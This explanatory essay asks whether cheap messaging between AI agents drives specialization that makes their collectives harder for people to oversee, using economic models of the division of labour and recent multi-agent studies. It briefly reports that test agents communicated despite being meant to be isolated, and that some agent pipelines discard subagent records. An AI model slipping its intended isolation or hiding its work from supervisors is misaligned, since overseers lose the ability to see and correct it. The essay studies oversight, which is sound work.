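# Whether cheap communication between AI agents makes specialized systems harder to oversee

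## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, and these agents can exchange information far faster than people can. Economists have long argued that the difficulty of coordinating people limits how narrowly they specialize. If agents can coordinate more easily, then by the same reasoning, groups of them may split their work into very narrow parts, perhaps so narrow that no person can follow what the group as a whole is doing.

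Suppose a company wants to move its billing software to a new programming language. It could give the whole job to one agent, which reads the old code, rewrites it, tests the result and reports back. If a supervisor later wants to know why the new software rounds sales tax a certain way, they have one record to search. The record may be long, but it is in chronological order, and the agent that chose the rounding rule had also read the rest of the code.

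The company could instead use twenty agents that message one another. One reads only the database, another converts only the tax rules, another writes only tests, and so on. Each agent's record is short, and the supervisor can check the tax agent's output against a short list of requirements. The reason for the rounding rule may be harder to find, because the tax agent may have relied on a message from the database agent, which relied on a message from a third agent. Twenty agents can form 190 different pairs, and no agent needs to understand the whole job. But the agents have to put into messages what a single agent might never have spelled out, so the supervisor may have a fuller written record of some decisions than with one agent.

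### Terms

An *agent* is an AI model that takes actions over many steps towards a task, with its own tools and its own context (the text and data in front of it at a given moment). In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give the example of an agent that is told to make $1 million on a retail platform from an investment of $100,000 and left to plan how. An agent's *transcript* is the record of its inputs, reasoning, messages and actions.

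A *collective* is a set of agents that exchange information and affect one another's work, whether or not anyone designed them as a group. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents communicated and worked together even though the company had meant to isolate them.

*Specialization* measures how small a share of the tasks each agent covers. It can come from the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which can make it good at one kind of work and poor at others. It can come from context and tools, as when one copy of a model has the customer database and another has the test suite. Or it can come only from the role an agent takes for a job, in which case a new instruction is enough to turn a tester into a translator. An agent specialized only by role is still a *generalist*, an agent that performs, or could perform, all the tasks of the job itself. A supervisor can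 ask it to explain or redo another agent's part, which a model that never learned that part cannot do.

*Coordination cost* is everything lost in combining the work of several agents, including losses from messages, misunderstandings, waiting, conflict and checking. *Bandwidth*, a narrower idea, is how much information one agent can pass to another per unit of time or money. *Oversight* is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it and correct it.

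### The argument in three links

The worry about specialized agents is a chain of three claims:

1. Cheap messages between agents lower the cost of coordination.
2. Lower coordination cost leads agents to specialize.
3. Specialized agents are harder for people to oversee.

Each of the three claims can be false even if the other two are true. The case for the claim about cheap messages rests on a real difference between people and machines. Human communication is slow, as Hadfield and Koh point out, and people know more than they can put into words, while artificial agents can send and process information almost instantly. But sending messages is only part of the work of coordination. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, describes a code review in which one agent finds a flaw in how users log in that changes what a second agent should conclude about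 the program's design. The agent in charge has to notice the connection and pass the information on. The guide warns that after several such *hand-offs*, critical details often disappear or get lost in summaries. Higher bandwidth allows a longer message, but the sender still has to work out what the recipient needs to know. Cheap messages can even raise the total cost, since agents sometimes keep replying to one another and spend money without making progress.

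Cheaper coordination also may not lead to specialization, because it might let an organization grow without making anyone's job in it narrower. Hadfield and Koh report a model in which falling organizational costs abruptly turn an economy of many specialized firms into one with a few large firms active across many industries. The people or agents inside those large firms could still have narrow jobs, but the model shows that cheaper coordination does not necessarily increase specialization at every level. With AI in particular, if one model already does every part of a job well, it is not obvious what anyone gains by giving each copy a small piece.

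A narrow job can be easy to check. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering team that listed its people and agents with a role for each, and found that specific roles made it easier for people to track who was responsible for what. This is a company's account of its own working habits, without measurements, but it fits common experience of managing people and suggests that specialization can make oversight easier.

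Specialized systems could also be harder to oversee simply because they contain many agents. A thousand identical generalists produce a thousand transcripts, which is more than a supervisor can read. Testing whether specialization itself makes oversight harder would require comparing groups of the same size that divide their work differently.

### Where the ideas come from

The classic example of specialization is the pin factory in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Making a pin took about eighteen operations. Smith had seen a small factory where ten workers divided these among themselves, some doing two or three, and together made upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He reckoned that if they had worked separately and without training in the trade, none of them could have made twenty a day, so the gain was at least 240-fold.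 He attributed it to three things: workers grow more skilled at a task they repeat, they lose no time changing from one kind of work to another, and people who concentrate on one operation tend to invent machines for it.

The same chapter explains why people have noticed the division of labour least where it may have gone furthest. In a minor trade like pin-making, all the workers often fit into one workshop, where a visitor can see the whole process. The great manufactures may divide the work into many more parts, but each branch employs too many people to fit in one building, so a visitor seldom sees more than one branch at a time. In this account, the work is hard to see because of the number of workers and the space they take up, not because each job is narrow. The thousand generalists present the same difficulty.

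In *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, Smith explains what limits specialization. A Highland farmer had to be butcher, baker and brewer for the family because no specialist lived within reach. A full-time nail-maker there could have made 300,000 nails a year but would not have sold even 1,000, a single day's output. Cheap transport removed this limit by bringing in more customers. Six or eight men with a ship could carry as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty wagons and four hundred horses, so trades first subdivided along coasts and navigable rivers.

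Adam Smith's argument about ships was about moving goods to buyers, and the limit on specialization was demand. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy later built a model in which the limit is the cost of coordinating the specialists. The worry about AI agents rests on this later model, because agents use messages to coordinate with each other, not to reach more buyers.

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why firms have managers if prices already coordinate production. Economists held that workers and materials move to wherever they earn most, but inside a firm, a worker changes department because a manager says so. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Directing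 work has its own costs, which tend to rise as a firm takes on more transactions, especially dissimilar or distant ones. So a firm grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

In Coase's theory, better communication can make firms larger or smaller. Coase first wrote that the telephone and the telegraph tend to make firms larger because they reduce the cost of organizing work at a distance. He added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market, and that firms will shrink if the telephone reduces that cost by more. The theory concerns the boundaries of firms and leaves open how broad each worker's job is. Coase also rejected the idea that specialists need a manager to coordinate them, since prices can do it too. By the same reasoning, a collective of specialized AI agents need not have anyone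 in charge.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) applied similar economic reasoning to the inside of a mind. He imagined a future in which people can "upload" themselves, meaning run their minds on computers, and make many copies. Researchers then learn to isolate single cognitive abilities as modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, which creates pressure to standardize, and some modules may specialize in translating between rival standards. Uploads begin to buy abilities they used to have. One rents time from a firm called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. to do its accounts, another hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and others use executive modules to manage their personal affairs. Uploads that prefer to do everything themselves are like people who knit their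 own cardigans, and more efficient competitors eventually displace them.

Bostrom took seriously the possibility that this would not happen. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, and both might have to fit the executive module. The most efficient bundle of abilities might then be about the size of a human mind. But he saw no strong reason to count on that. Human-like minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurology, and those constraints change once it becomes possible to copy modules freely and send high-bandwidth signals between parts of different brains.

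Bostrom presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast. He wanted to undermine confidence that evolution, left alone, leads somewhere good. He worried that a society of modules might be rich and technically brilliant but contain no conscious being whose welfare matters, which is a different concern from the loss of oversight. But in both his scenario and the argument about AI agents, high bandwidth and competition together break generalists into parts.

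### How developers combine agents today

Present arrangements are much simpler than Bostrom's. For most purposes, Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns recommends starting with a *coordinator*, an agent that assigns work to other agents, usually called subagents, and combines their results. OpenAI offers this as a built-in feature of GPT-6.2 Astra and several of its other models. The coordinator can start subagents, send them messages, give them more work, wait for them or interrupt them. Subagents can also start their own subagents. By default, three run at a time, and there is no fixed limit on the total for a job. In one of OpenAI's examples, three agents review a proposed code change, one looking for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests.

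All three agents run on the same model and have the same tools. They differ only in the task they receive and the context they build up, so their specialization is in role and context, not weights. OpenAI's system labels each piece of output with the name of the agent that produced it, but the example program discards everything except the coordinator's final answer. A supervisor therefore sees only that answer unless a developer changes the code.

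Agents can also work as peers, with a shared forum instead of a coordinator. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all had the same prompt. They discussed the work on a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The agents built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of search. This is a little direct evidence that agents able to talk will divide up work without being told how. The task was favourable because a flaw that one agent missed did not spoil another's work. Anthropic adds that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but that they still have trouble dealing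 with each other as long-lived equals.

Putting agents on a forum also doesn't guarantee that they will achieve anything together. MoltBook is a social platform with more than two million AI agents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed test agents on it to see whether the population could reason jointly, pool information or interact at a basic level, and found a "stark absence of collective intelligence".

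In a fixed pipeline, the order of steps is set before work begins. Anthropic's article on human-agent teams describes how one of the company's engineering leaders used such a pipeline to clear a backlog of software tasks. One set of agents read every item, checked whether anyone was already working on it and scored the unclaimed ones for complexity. Another set wrote the code changes for the items of low and medium complexity. At first people reviewed every decision. Later they taught the agents to refer to them only the decisions that needed human judgment. This saved people much attention, but it also meant relying on the agents to recognize those decisions. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Multiagent orchestration* describes a variant in which an agent writes the program that runs the other agents and combines their results.

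The arrangements differ in how easily a person can reconstruct events afterwards. With a coordinator, a developer can follow one agent's decisions in sequence. Anthropic's guide contrasts this with a "message bus", where agents publish events and other agents react to the kinds they subscribe to. Developers can add new specialists to such a system without changing its existing connections. But when one security alert sets off a cascade across five agents, developers need careful logging and have to match the agents' records against each other to find out what happened.

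## How coordination cost limits specialization

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1992) presents a formal model of human workers in which cheaper coordination leads to narrower jobs. This section goes through the model in full because it is short and is the clearest version of the argument. In some other economic models, better communication leaves each worker with a broader job.

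### The gain from a narrower job

In Becker and Murphy's model, a team makes one product by doing a great many tasks, represented as the points on a line from 0 to 1. The team has to do every task, and the task with the lowest output limits the output of the whole, just as a factory with 100 car bodies and 60 engines can finish only 60 cars. All workers start out identical, and each of the team's n members takes an equal share of the line, 1/n. A larger n therefore means both a larger team and narrower jobs. In a team of 25, for example, each worker does 4% of the tasks.

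A narrow job pays because workers can spend time learning a task as well as doing it, and what they learn makes every later hour on that task more productive. Suppose a worker spends L hours learning a task and W hours doing it. The output on that task is

output = d · H^γ · L^θ · W

H is general knowledge, which a worker brings to any task, and γ (gamma) is how strongly it affects productivity. The constant d only sets the scale. The most important symbol is θ (theta), which measures how strongly learning time affects productivity. If θ were zero, learning would not raise productivity, and a specialist would be no better at a task than anyone else. The larger θ is, the more a worker gains from concentrating on a few tasks, so θ can be called the returns to narrowness.

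A worker with T hours for a task divides them between learning and doing to produce as much as possible. The best division gives a fraction θ/(1+θ) of the time to learning, which is a third if θ is 0.5. Output is then AH^γ · T^(1+θ), where A = dθ^θ(1+θ)^−(1+θ) is a constant. Because the exponent on T is larger than one, doubling the hours more than doubles the output. If θ is 0.5, output rises to about 2.8 times its previous level.

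Each worker has one unit of time to spread over a share 1/n of the tasks. Each task therefore gets n times as many hours as a lone worker could give it, and the team's output is AH^γ · n^(1+θ). Dividing by the n members gives the output per member before any cost of coordination:

B = AH^γ · n^θ

B rises with n whenever θ is above zero. If nothing else mattered, everyone in the market should join a single team, and only the number of people available would limit how specialized jobs became. Smith's claim is therefore a special case of Becker and Murphy's model, in which coordination costs are zero.

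### The best size of team

Becker and Murphy assume that the coordination cost per member, C(n), rises with the number of specialists, n. Each member is left with B − C, where B is output per member before coordination costs. A team should keep adding members, and narrowing their jobs, as long as one more member raises B by more than it raises C. The best n is where the two increases are equal.

In a later part of the paper, on economic growth, they give the cost a specific form:

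C = λn^β

The symbol λ (lambda) is the level of coordination cost, and β (beta) describes how fast the cost grows with the team. With β = 1, doubling the team doubles the cost to each member, which is roughly what happens if every member has to deal with every other. (The formula also charges a lone worker λ, although that worker has nobody to coordinate with.)

Finding the best team is now a short piece of calculus. One more member adds θAH^γ · n^(θ−1) to output per member and λβ · n^(β−1) to cost per member. Setting these equal and collecting the powers of n gives n^(β−θ) = θAH^γ/(λβ), and so

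best n = (θAH^γ / (λβ))^(1/(β−θ))

This requires β to be larger than θ. Otherwise the coordination cost never catches up with the gain from specialization, and the team grows until it includes everyone available.

Becker and Murphy don't assign numbers to these symbols, so the values here are only illustrative. If AH^γ is 10, β is 1, θ is 0.5 and λ is 1, the formula gives 5 squared, or 25 workers. If λ falls to 0.1, it gives 50 squared, or 2,500. The table compares these results with a case in which θ is 0.05.

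| θ | λ | Best team (whole workers) | Output per member before coordination | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 | 10.8 | 0.5 | 10.3 |

When θ is 0.5, a tenfold fall in λ, the level of coordination cost, makes each job a hundred times narrower, from 4% of the tasks to 0.04%. Each member of the larger team then spends ten times as much on coordination, because it has become worthwhile to coordinate with a hundred times as many people. In this model, coordination takes a fraction θ/β of output at the best team size, here one half, whatever the value of λ. This suggests that cheaper communication won't leave a supervisor with less to read.

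When θ is 0.05, the formula gives about 0.5 workers at the higher cost. Half a worker makes no sense as a team, so the best arrangement is one worker who does everything. At the lower cost, the formula gives 5.4, and a team of five comes out only about 4% ahead of a lone worker, who would produce 9.9. Almost any further inconvenience would cancel that gain. (Holding AH^γ at 10 in both cases is a simplification, since A depends on θ. With the same d and H in both cases, the low-θ teams would have about 1 and 12 members, still nowhere near 2,500.)

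The same improvement in communication can produce extreme specialists or almost none, depending on how much agents gain from narrowing their work.

Among people, the returns to specialization seem to differ a lot between kinds of work. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment that rotated supermarket cashiers between two jobs. In the usual job they scanned purchases and took payment, and in the other they only scanned. They scanned over 10% faster in the narrower job, and learning did not explain the difference. In the usual job, cashiers who scanned faster took longer to collect payment, so the two tasks seem to have competed for their effort.

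Liu (2025) followed 64,400 software teams on GitHub from 2017 to 2023 and found, in the preliminary draft *How does the Division of Labor Affect Team Productivity?*, that more specialized teams produced less. Some teams adopted a feature that spread tasks evenly among members. Compared with similar teams that did not adopt it, they became less specialized, their output rose by 21% in quantity and 4% in quality, and their members communicated 13% more. Liu thinks the exchange of knowledge between tasks explains much of the gain in output.

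Liu measured what teams on GitHub produced after any coordination losses, which is B − C, so the result doesn't show that θ is negative in software. Specialists may have been better at their own tasks but lost more than that advantage in working with one another. The data weakly support this, since projects accepted code from specialized teams slightly more often, but those teams took about a day longer to resolve users' problems. Faster communication would help such teams if most of the loss came from communication, but it might not help much if they lost ideas that come only from working on several parts of a program.

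### What cheap messages leave untouched

Becker and Murphy's coordination cost, C, includes much more than the cost of messages. Workers shirk more in a large team because each gets a smaller share of what the team produces. A specialist whose part is indispensable can also hold up the others by demanding a larger share. As the number of specialists grows, production is more likely to break down because their tasks do not fit together or one member gives another misleading information. These costs depend on whether the members trust one another, whether courts enforce contracts, and whether laws are stable.

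Of the problems on this list, hold-up has the least to do with bandwidth. Becker and Murphy cite Chari and Jones (1991), *A Reconsideration of the Problem of Social Cost*, which examines what happens when private owners hold all the rights needed to provide a public good. Each owner has a monopoly on something the others need, which encourages strategic behaviour. Owners who could exchange offers faster would still be able to refuse them.

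Misleading information can remain a problem even when messages are easy to send, because an easily sent message is not necessarily believable. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company that has to assign a new employee, Sally, to a demanding job or an easy one without knowing how able she is. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job only if she can do it well, she has no reason to lie, and the company can ask her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim to be able either way, and the company learns nothing from her answer. If she would like to exaggerate only a little, the company can learn roughly how able she is, but not precisely. Farrell and Rabin note that real people lie less than this theory predicts. Within the theory, though, the conflict of interest limits how much the company can learn, and more bandwidth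 would not remove that conflict.

Coordination can also become easier without any change in communication. Becker and Murphy give the example of the traditional family, whose members could divide their work extensively because they cared about one another and so had less reason to shirk or haggle over shares.

Suppose that in the earlier example, where λ = 1, messages account for half the coordination cost, and shirking, hold-up and misunderstanding for the other half. Making messages free would lower λ only to 0.5. With θ at 0.5, the best team size would grow from 25 to 100 workers, compared with 2,500 if the whole cost fell tenfold. If messages accounted for only a fifth of the cost, making them free would raise the best team size to about 39.

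Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, applies the same reasoning to managers. In that model, AI reduces the time a manager needs for each worker, but some consequential decisions still need a person's attention, such as whether to run a contested news story. If each worker takes a tenth of a manager's time, the manager can handle ten workers. If AI can reduce this to a fiftieth but no further, the manager can never handle more than fifty, however much AI the firm buys. Without a minimum time per worker, there is no limit. Farach assumes this minimum and does not measure it, and the model covers how many workers a manager can supervise, not how narrow their jobs are.

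*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how much messages help AI agents coordinate. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but they often required changes to the same code. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. Compared with pairs that could not send messages, pairs that could made significantly fewer conflicting edits for most of the models, but there was no significant difference in success. In one failed run, the agents had agreed on who would edit which lines but had never discussed the values their code should use.

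Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs and attributed only 26% of the failures to communication, such as a question that got no answer. In 32%, an agent had not done what it promised. In the largest group, the remaining 42%, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, and the partner received the message but carried on as if it had not been told. These are percentages of failures, so they do not translate directly into shares of λ.

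The models in that study date from 2025, and better models may well coordinate better. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which gave pairs of models only tasks that one model could do alone, found that the penalty for pairing varied consistently with both the models' capability and the type of task. In November 2026, *Organizing Intelligence* still described severe friction in communication and alignment within teams of AI agents. It cites OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems and find that, in training, the agents easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the work.

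AI might also change β, the rate at which coordination cost grows with the team. This could matter more than a change in λ. If β were 2 instead of 1 in the example with θ at 0.5, a tenfold fall in λ would increase the best team size only from about 2 workers to about 9. *The Headless Firm* (2026) hypothesizes that AI agents can make total coordination cost grow more slowly than the complexity of the system. For this to happen, the agents must connect to tools through a shared standard, so that each new part needs one connection instead of one to every other part. People must also be able to reuse the tests that check the results, instead of writing new ones for each combination of agents. If complexity here means the number of specialists, the cost per member would then fall as the team grew, and coordination cost would no longer limit specialization in Becker and Murphy's model. The hypothesis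 fails if the parts supplied by different providers depend increasingly on one another as their number grows.

### Where people stop dividing the work

Two of Becker and Murphy's examples show that slow communication is often not what limits specialization. Most paediatricians in a city do not specialize in one childhood disease, though they would surely learn more about it if they did. Parents often do not know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists to get adequate care. Even if the doctors could exchange complete records instantly, someone would still have to work out which of them the child needed. Specialists are more common for liver disease and cancer, where detection and treatment take so much knowledge that the extra coordination is worth it.

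Historians could become more expert by each studying only a few years, but they would have to coordinate with several others because the events of those years depend on what came before and after. Studying a longer, fairly self-contained period requires less coordination. Becker and Murphy's model leaves out the choice of where to divide the work because they assume, for simplicity, that every task depends on the others to the same degree. In practice, a manager can have quite narrow specialists who need little coordination if the job is divided where few tasks on one side depend on tasks on the other. Specialists may be unable to make up for a poor division, however much they communicate.

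Hospital medicine provides data for testing this trade-off. American general physicians traditionally treated their patients both in clinics and in hospital, but since the mid-1990s many have handed hospital patients over to "hospitalists", doctors who work only there. *Coordination, Switching Costs and the Division of Labor in General Medicine* (Meltzer and Chung, 2011) models this as a choice between time spent travelling to the hospital and time spent communicating, since the physician has to explain the case and the hospitalist has to listen. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes a day. With one patient in hospital, handing over saves time if each doctor spends less than 15 minutes on communication. With six patients, the trip takes only five minutes per patient, so the limit for each doctor falls to two and a half minutes per patient.

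Meltzer and Chung tested the model on a national survey of physicians from 2004 and 2005. Physicians who reported two or more problems, such as late reports or hospital errors, used hospitalists for a share of their hospital patients that was 11 percentage points lower. In the most congested cities, where the trip to the hospital presumably took longer, the share was 11 points higher. Both results fit the theory, but the survey didn't measure communication costs directly. A doctor who sees many errors in a hospital may keep treating patients there out of distrust, even if communication is easy. Meltzer and Chung also expect dividing care between two doctors to cause some loss however good communication becomes, because some patients have a close relationship with their own doctor and go to the hospital often. They suggest such patients may be better off with the same doctor in and out of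 the hospital.

### Market size and general knowledge

The number of people in the market, N, still matters in the model if it is smaller than the best team size. In the example with θ at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, the best team has 2,500 members. If only 400 people are available, all of them join one team, each does 1/400 of the tasks, and each produces 160 instead of 250. In this case the size of the market limits specialization, as Smith argued, and cheaper coordination would not make the jobs any narrower.

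Becker and Murphy think market size rarely limits specialization in a modern economy. A large city has many psychiatrists and copy editors with nearly the same skills, and if market size were the limit, each would have specialized further until nobody offered the same service. They apply the same reasoning to Adam Smith's example of pin making. England had several pin factories, and pins were cheap to ship, so the factories could have combined and divided the work more finely. If they stayed separate because combining would have cost more than it gained, coordination was the limit there too. Becker and Murphy admit that their examples have other possible explanations, such as that specialists who look alike really differ in quality or serve separate local markets.

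Some later evidence supports their view. *Self-employment within the firm* reports a survey of workers' time use in which specialization was limited in large firms as well as small ones, and most limited in industries that customize more of their products. The supply of workers is even less likely to limit specialization among AI agents, since a developer can start more copies of a model as long as the budget lasts.

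General knowledge, H, is the other factor that makes jobs narrower in the model. It increases what a worker gets out of each hour of learning, and so the gain from concentrating on fewer tasks. In the example with θ at 0.5 and λ at 1, doubling AH^γ from 10 to 20 increases the best team size from 25 to 100, exactly as halving λ would. Becker and Murphy use this to explain the history of the professions. Probably no more than 15% of physicians specialized in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the time they wrote. British civil engineers founded an institute in 1818, followed by mechanical engineers in 1847 and electrical engineers in 1871. Becker and Murphy add that specializing also gives people more reason to invest in knowledge.

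In Becker and Murphy's model, specialization increases both when coordination costs fall and when workers have more general knowledge. If groups of AI agents become more specialized over the next few years, while the models learn more and communication gets cheaper, either or both changes could be the cause. More knowledge increases specialization in the model, even though one might expect workers who know more to need specialists less, because Becker and Murphy assume that general knowledge usually makes learning a particular task more worthwhile. If general knowledge instead lets a worker do the task well without learning it separately, more of it could reduce the benefit of specializing.

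Becker and Murphy also note that modern expertise comes partly at the expense of "ignorance about what other people do", which bears directly on oversight. In their model, this ignorance costs the team something only if it leads to mistakes or disputes among the members. A customer or regulator who cannot work out why a product turned out as it did also bears a cost, but the team does not pay it, so it is not part of the coordination cost, C. If the team had to pay it, its members would have broader jobs. With θ at 0.5 and λ at 0.1, an oversight cost as large as the coordination cost, and growing with the team in the same way, would reduce the best team from 2,500 workers to 625.

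## When better communication does not narrow the worker

In Becker and Murphy's model, easier coordination leads to narrower jobs unless the team runs out of workers. By that reasoning, e-mail and computer networks should have narrowed people's jobs in the 1990s, but many workplace studies found broader jobs, more teamwork and more communication. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) explains this with a model in which people can also coordinate without communicating, by agreeing on a plan and sticking to it. In the economist Luis Garicano's model, easier communication does make workers narrower, but they become narrow by knowing less and asking a manager more often.

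### Sticking to the plan or adapting

Dessein and Santos borrow an example from a business book about product design at Kodak. Several groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time, from one basic design. They made changes, often improvements, without telling the other groups, and the parts usually did not fit together. A company with this problem can forbid changes, get the groups to tell each other about them, or have the same group design more of the parts. The model is about how to choose among these remedies.

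A product requires m tasks, and each worker does t of them. Only the worker doing a task sees its local conditions, such as an unusual request from a customer. Adapting the task to those conditions improves it, but the other tasks then have to be adjusted to match. A worker who does both tasks adjusts perfectly, whereas a message to a colleague gets through with probability p. If it doesn't, the colleague continues as if nothing had changed, and the sender never learns that the message failed. Broader jobs also require more labour, as in Smith's pin factory.

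The worker's best response is to go only part of the way from the plan to what the local conditions call for. The fraction is

v / (v + k(m − t)(1 − p))

Here v is how much it matters that a task suits its local conditions, and k is how much it matters that the tasks fit together. Other people do m − t of the tasks, and a message fails with probability 1 − p. If messages never fail, or one worker does everything, the fraction is 1 and the worker adapts fully.

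The firm then chooses t. Its loss per task from poor adaptation and poor fit is v times the variance of local conditions, times one minus the fraction above. To this it adds the labour cost. In one of Dessein and Santos's examples, m is 12, v is 3, k is 1, the variance is 2, and the labour cost per task is t/(12 − t). These numbers give the following results when all workers have the same number of tasks:

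| Chance that a message gets through (p) | Best number of tasks per worker | How far workers adapt to local conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 85% |

With no communication, workers stay close to the plan. Their colleagues can predict what they will do, so little goes wrong between tasks, and the firm can have very narrow jobs. When half the messages get through, the firm does better if it lets workers adapt more. But the other half fail, and those failures matter more because workers depart further from the plan. Giving one worker four tasks avoids some of those failures. Once nearly all messages get through, few failures remain, and narrow jobs are best again.

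Each worker has one task in both the top and bottom rows of the table, but the two groups would need very different oversight. A supervisor can check workers who stick close to a plan by comparing their work with it. If workers adapt to 85% of what they encounter, the plan is a poor guide to what they should have done, and the supervisor also needs to know the local conditions and the messages.

Broad jobs have only a small advantage in this example, since one-task jobs cost the firm about 1% more than four-task jobs at p = 0.5. If labour costs were a quarter higher at every job width, one-task jobs would be best there too. The example shows that better communication can broaden jobs, but it gives little reason to expect a large effect.

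The change can also be abrupt. In another example, the firm chooses how much to spend on communication, and every pair of tasks done by different people needs its own discussion. When communication is expensive, each worker does one of the twelve tasks. Once the cost falls below 1.205 in the model's units, the best job jumps from one task to six, with perfect communication and full freedom to adapt. Jobs narrow again only after the cost falls another 29%, to below 0.858. The jump happens because the changes reinforce one another. Workers with broader jobs can safely adapt more, which makes better communication with everyone else more valuable, and better communication makes adapting safer.

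Jobs start out this narrow only if adaptation matters less than a certain amount. If it matters more, even a firm with no communication gives each worker more than one task. If local conditions never varied, workers would have nothing to communicate and the firm would have no reason to broaden their jobs.

In Becker and Murphy's model, greater dependence between tasks raises the cost of coordination and so broadens jobs. In Dessein and Santos's model, it can lead a firm either to broaden jobs or to give up adaptation and narrow them. Dessein and Santos point to the assembly line, where the tasks have to be perfectly synchronized and each worker still does very little. The factory synchronizes the tasks by scripting every movement.

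Some of the evidence they cite supports the model's account of the choice between plans and communication. A study of 197 units of an employment agency found that units relied on meetings when their tasks were uncertain and on rules when their tasks were predictable. The link between custom work and broad jobs in *Self-employment within the firm* also fits the model. Customers of the Ugandan workshops in the paper's survey typically ask for their own dimensions and finishes, so each firm makes only a few of each product and struggles to set up a production line.

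The model assumes that everyone shares the firm's goal and that all jobs have the same number of tasks. If goals conflict, Dessein and Santos expect that workers might put too little effort into communicating, or adapt too much because they ignore the trouble this causes others. Jobs may also differ in how much freedom they allow. *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) assumes that people have limited attention for messages, and finds that the best organization uses communication to coordinate only a few tasks. Workers adapt those tasks more to events, and those tasks have more influence on the rest of the organization, while the other tasks stay close to the plan.

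### Asking instead of knowing

In Garicano's model, published in 2000, workers need knowledge to solve problems. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives a short version. Each worker meets many kinds of problem, some common and some rare. The worker can learn to solve a kind of problem, which has a cost, or pass it to a manager who can solve every kind, which takes up the manager's time. It is best for workers to learn to solve the common problems and ask the manager about the rare ones.

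Suppose a worker in a billing office handles 100 problems a week, of five kinds that come up 40, 24, 18, 12 and 6 times. Learning one kind and keeping up with it costs $50 a week. Asking about a problem takes five minutes of the manager's time, at $1 a minute. It pays to learn a kind if asking about it every time would cost more than $50. The kind that comes up 12 times would cost $60 in questions, so the worker learns it, along with the three more common kinds. The rarest would cost only $30, so the worker asks about it.

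If better communication cuts the time a question takes to two minutes, only the most common kind is still worth learning. The worker now asks 60 questions a week instead of 6. If the cost of learning then falls to $20, perhaps because of a good searchable database, the worker goes back to learning four kinds.

| Cost of a question | Cost of learning one kind of problem | Kinds the worker learns | Questions per week | Workers one manager can help in 40 hours |
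|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50 | 4 | 6 | 80 |
| $2 | $50 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| $2 | $20 | 4 | 6 | 200 |

Workers know less when questions take less time, and more when learning is easier. The number of workers per manager can rise or fall when questions get quicker, because workers ask more of them but each one takes less time. In this example, the number falls from 80 to 20. If a question then took only one minute, each worker would learn nothing and pass on all 100 problems, but a manager could help 24 workers.

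Bloom and colleagues illustrate the difference with ambassadors and nurses. When messages home took weeks, an ambassador could decide matters up to war and peace. Easier communication moved most of those decisions to the foreign ministry, and the ambassador's job is now largely to represent it. Easier access to information has instead given nurses more to decide, because they can use information technology to diagnose many complaints that once required a highly skilled physician.

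Specialists in Becker and Murphy's model do fewer tasks and know more about each one. The workers at the bottom of Garicano's hierarchy are not specialists in this sense. The billing worker still receives all five kinds of problem but understands fewer of them. If a supervisor asks why a customer received a refund, the worker may know only that the manager approved it. The supervisor can then ask the manager, but a manager who answers 1,200 questions a week, as in the second row, may not remember the case.

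*Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005) models people who also differ in skill. The less skilled learn less than they would if they worked alone, because they can ask others for directions. The most skilled apply their knowledge through large teams.

A hierarchy is useful only if it is hard to tell who can solve a problem. Bloom and colleagues point out that people with an electrical problem go straight to an electrician. If workers can always identify the right expert, experts can work side by side without a manager above them to sort the hard cases. Better communication may make experts easier to find as well as to question. If so, it could replace the manager with a set of specialists.

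Another requirement is that rare problems come up often enough to keep a manager busy. Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens tested this in *Division of Labor and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2021), using laboratory groups of three people who could not discuss who should do what. In each of twenty rounds, every member chose whether to be a worker or a manager and whether to learn common or rare knowledge. Suppose each worker has ten problems. If four of the ten require rare knowledge, a manager can solve eight for two workers but would solve only six as a third worker, so the group solves more problems with a manager. If only two require it, the manager can solve four but would solve eight as a worker.

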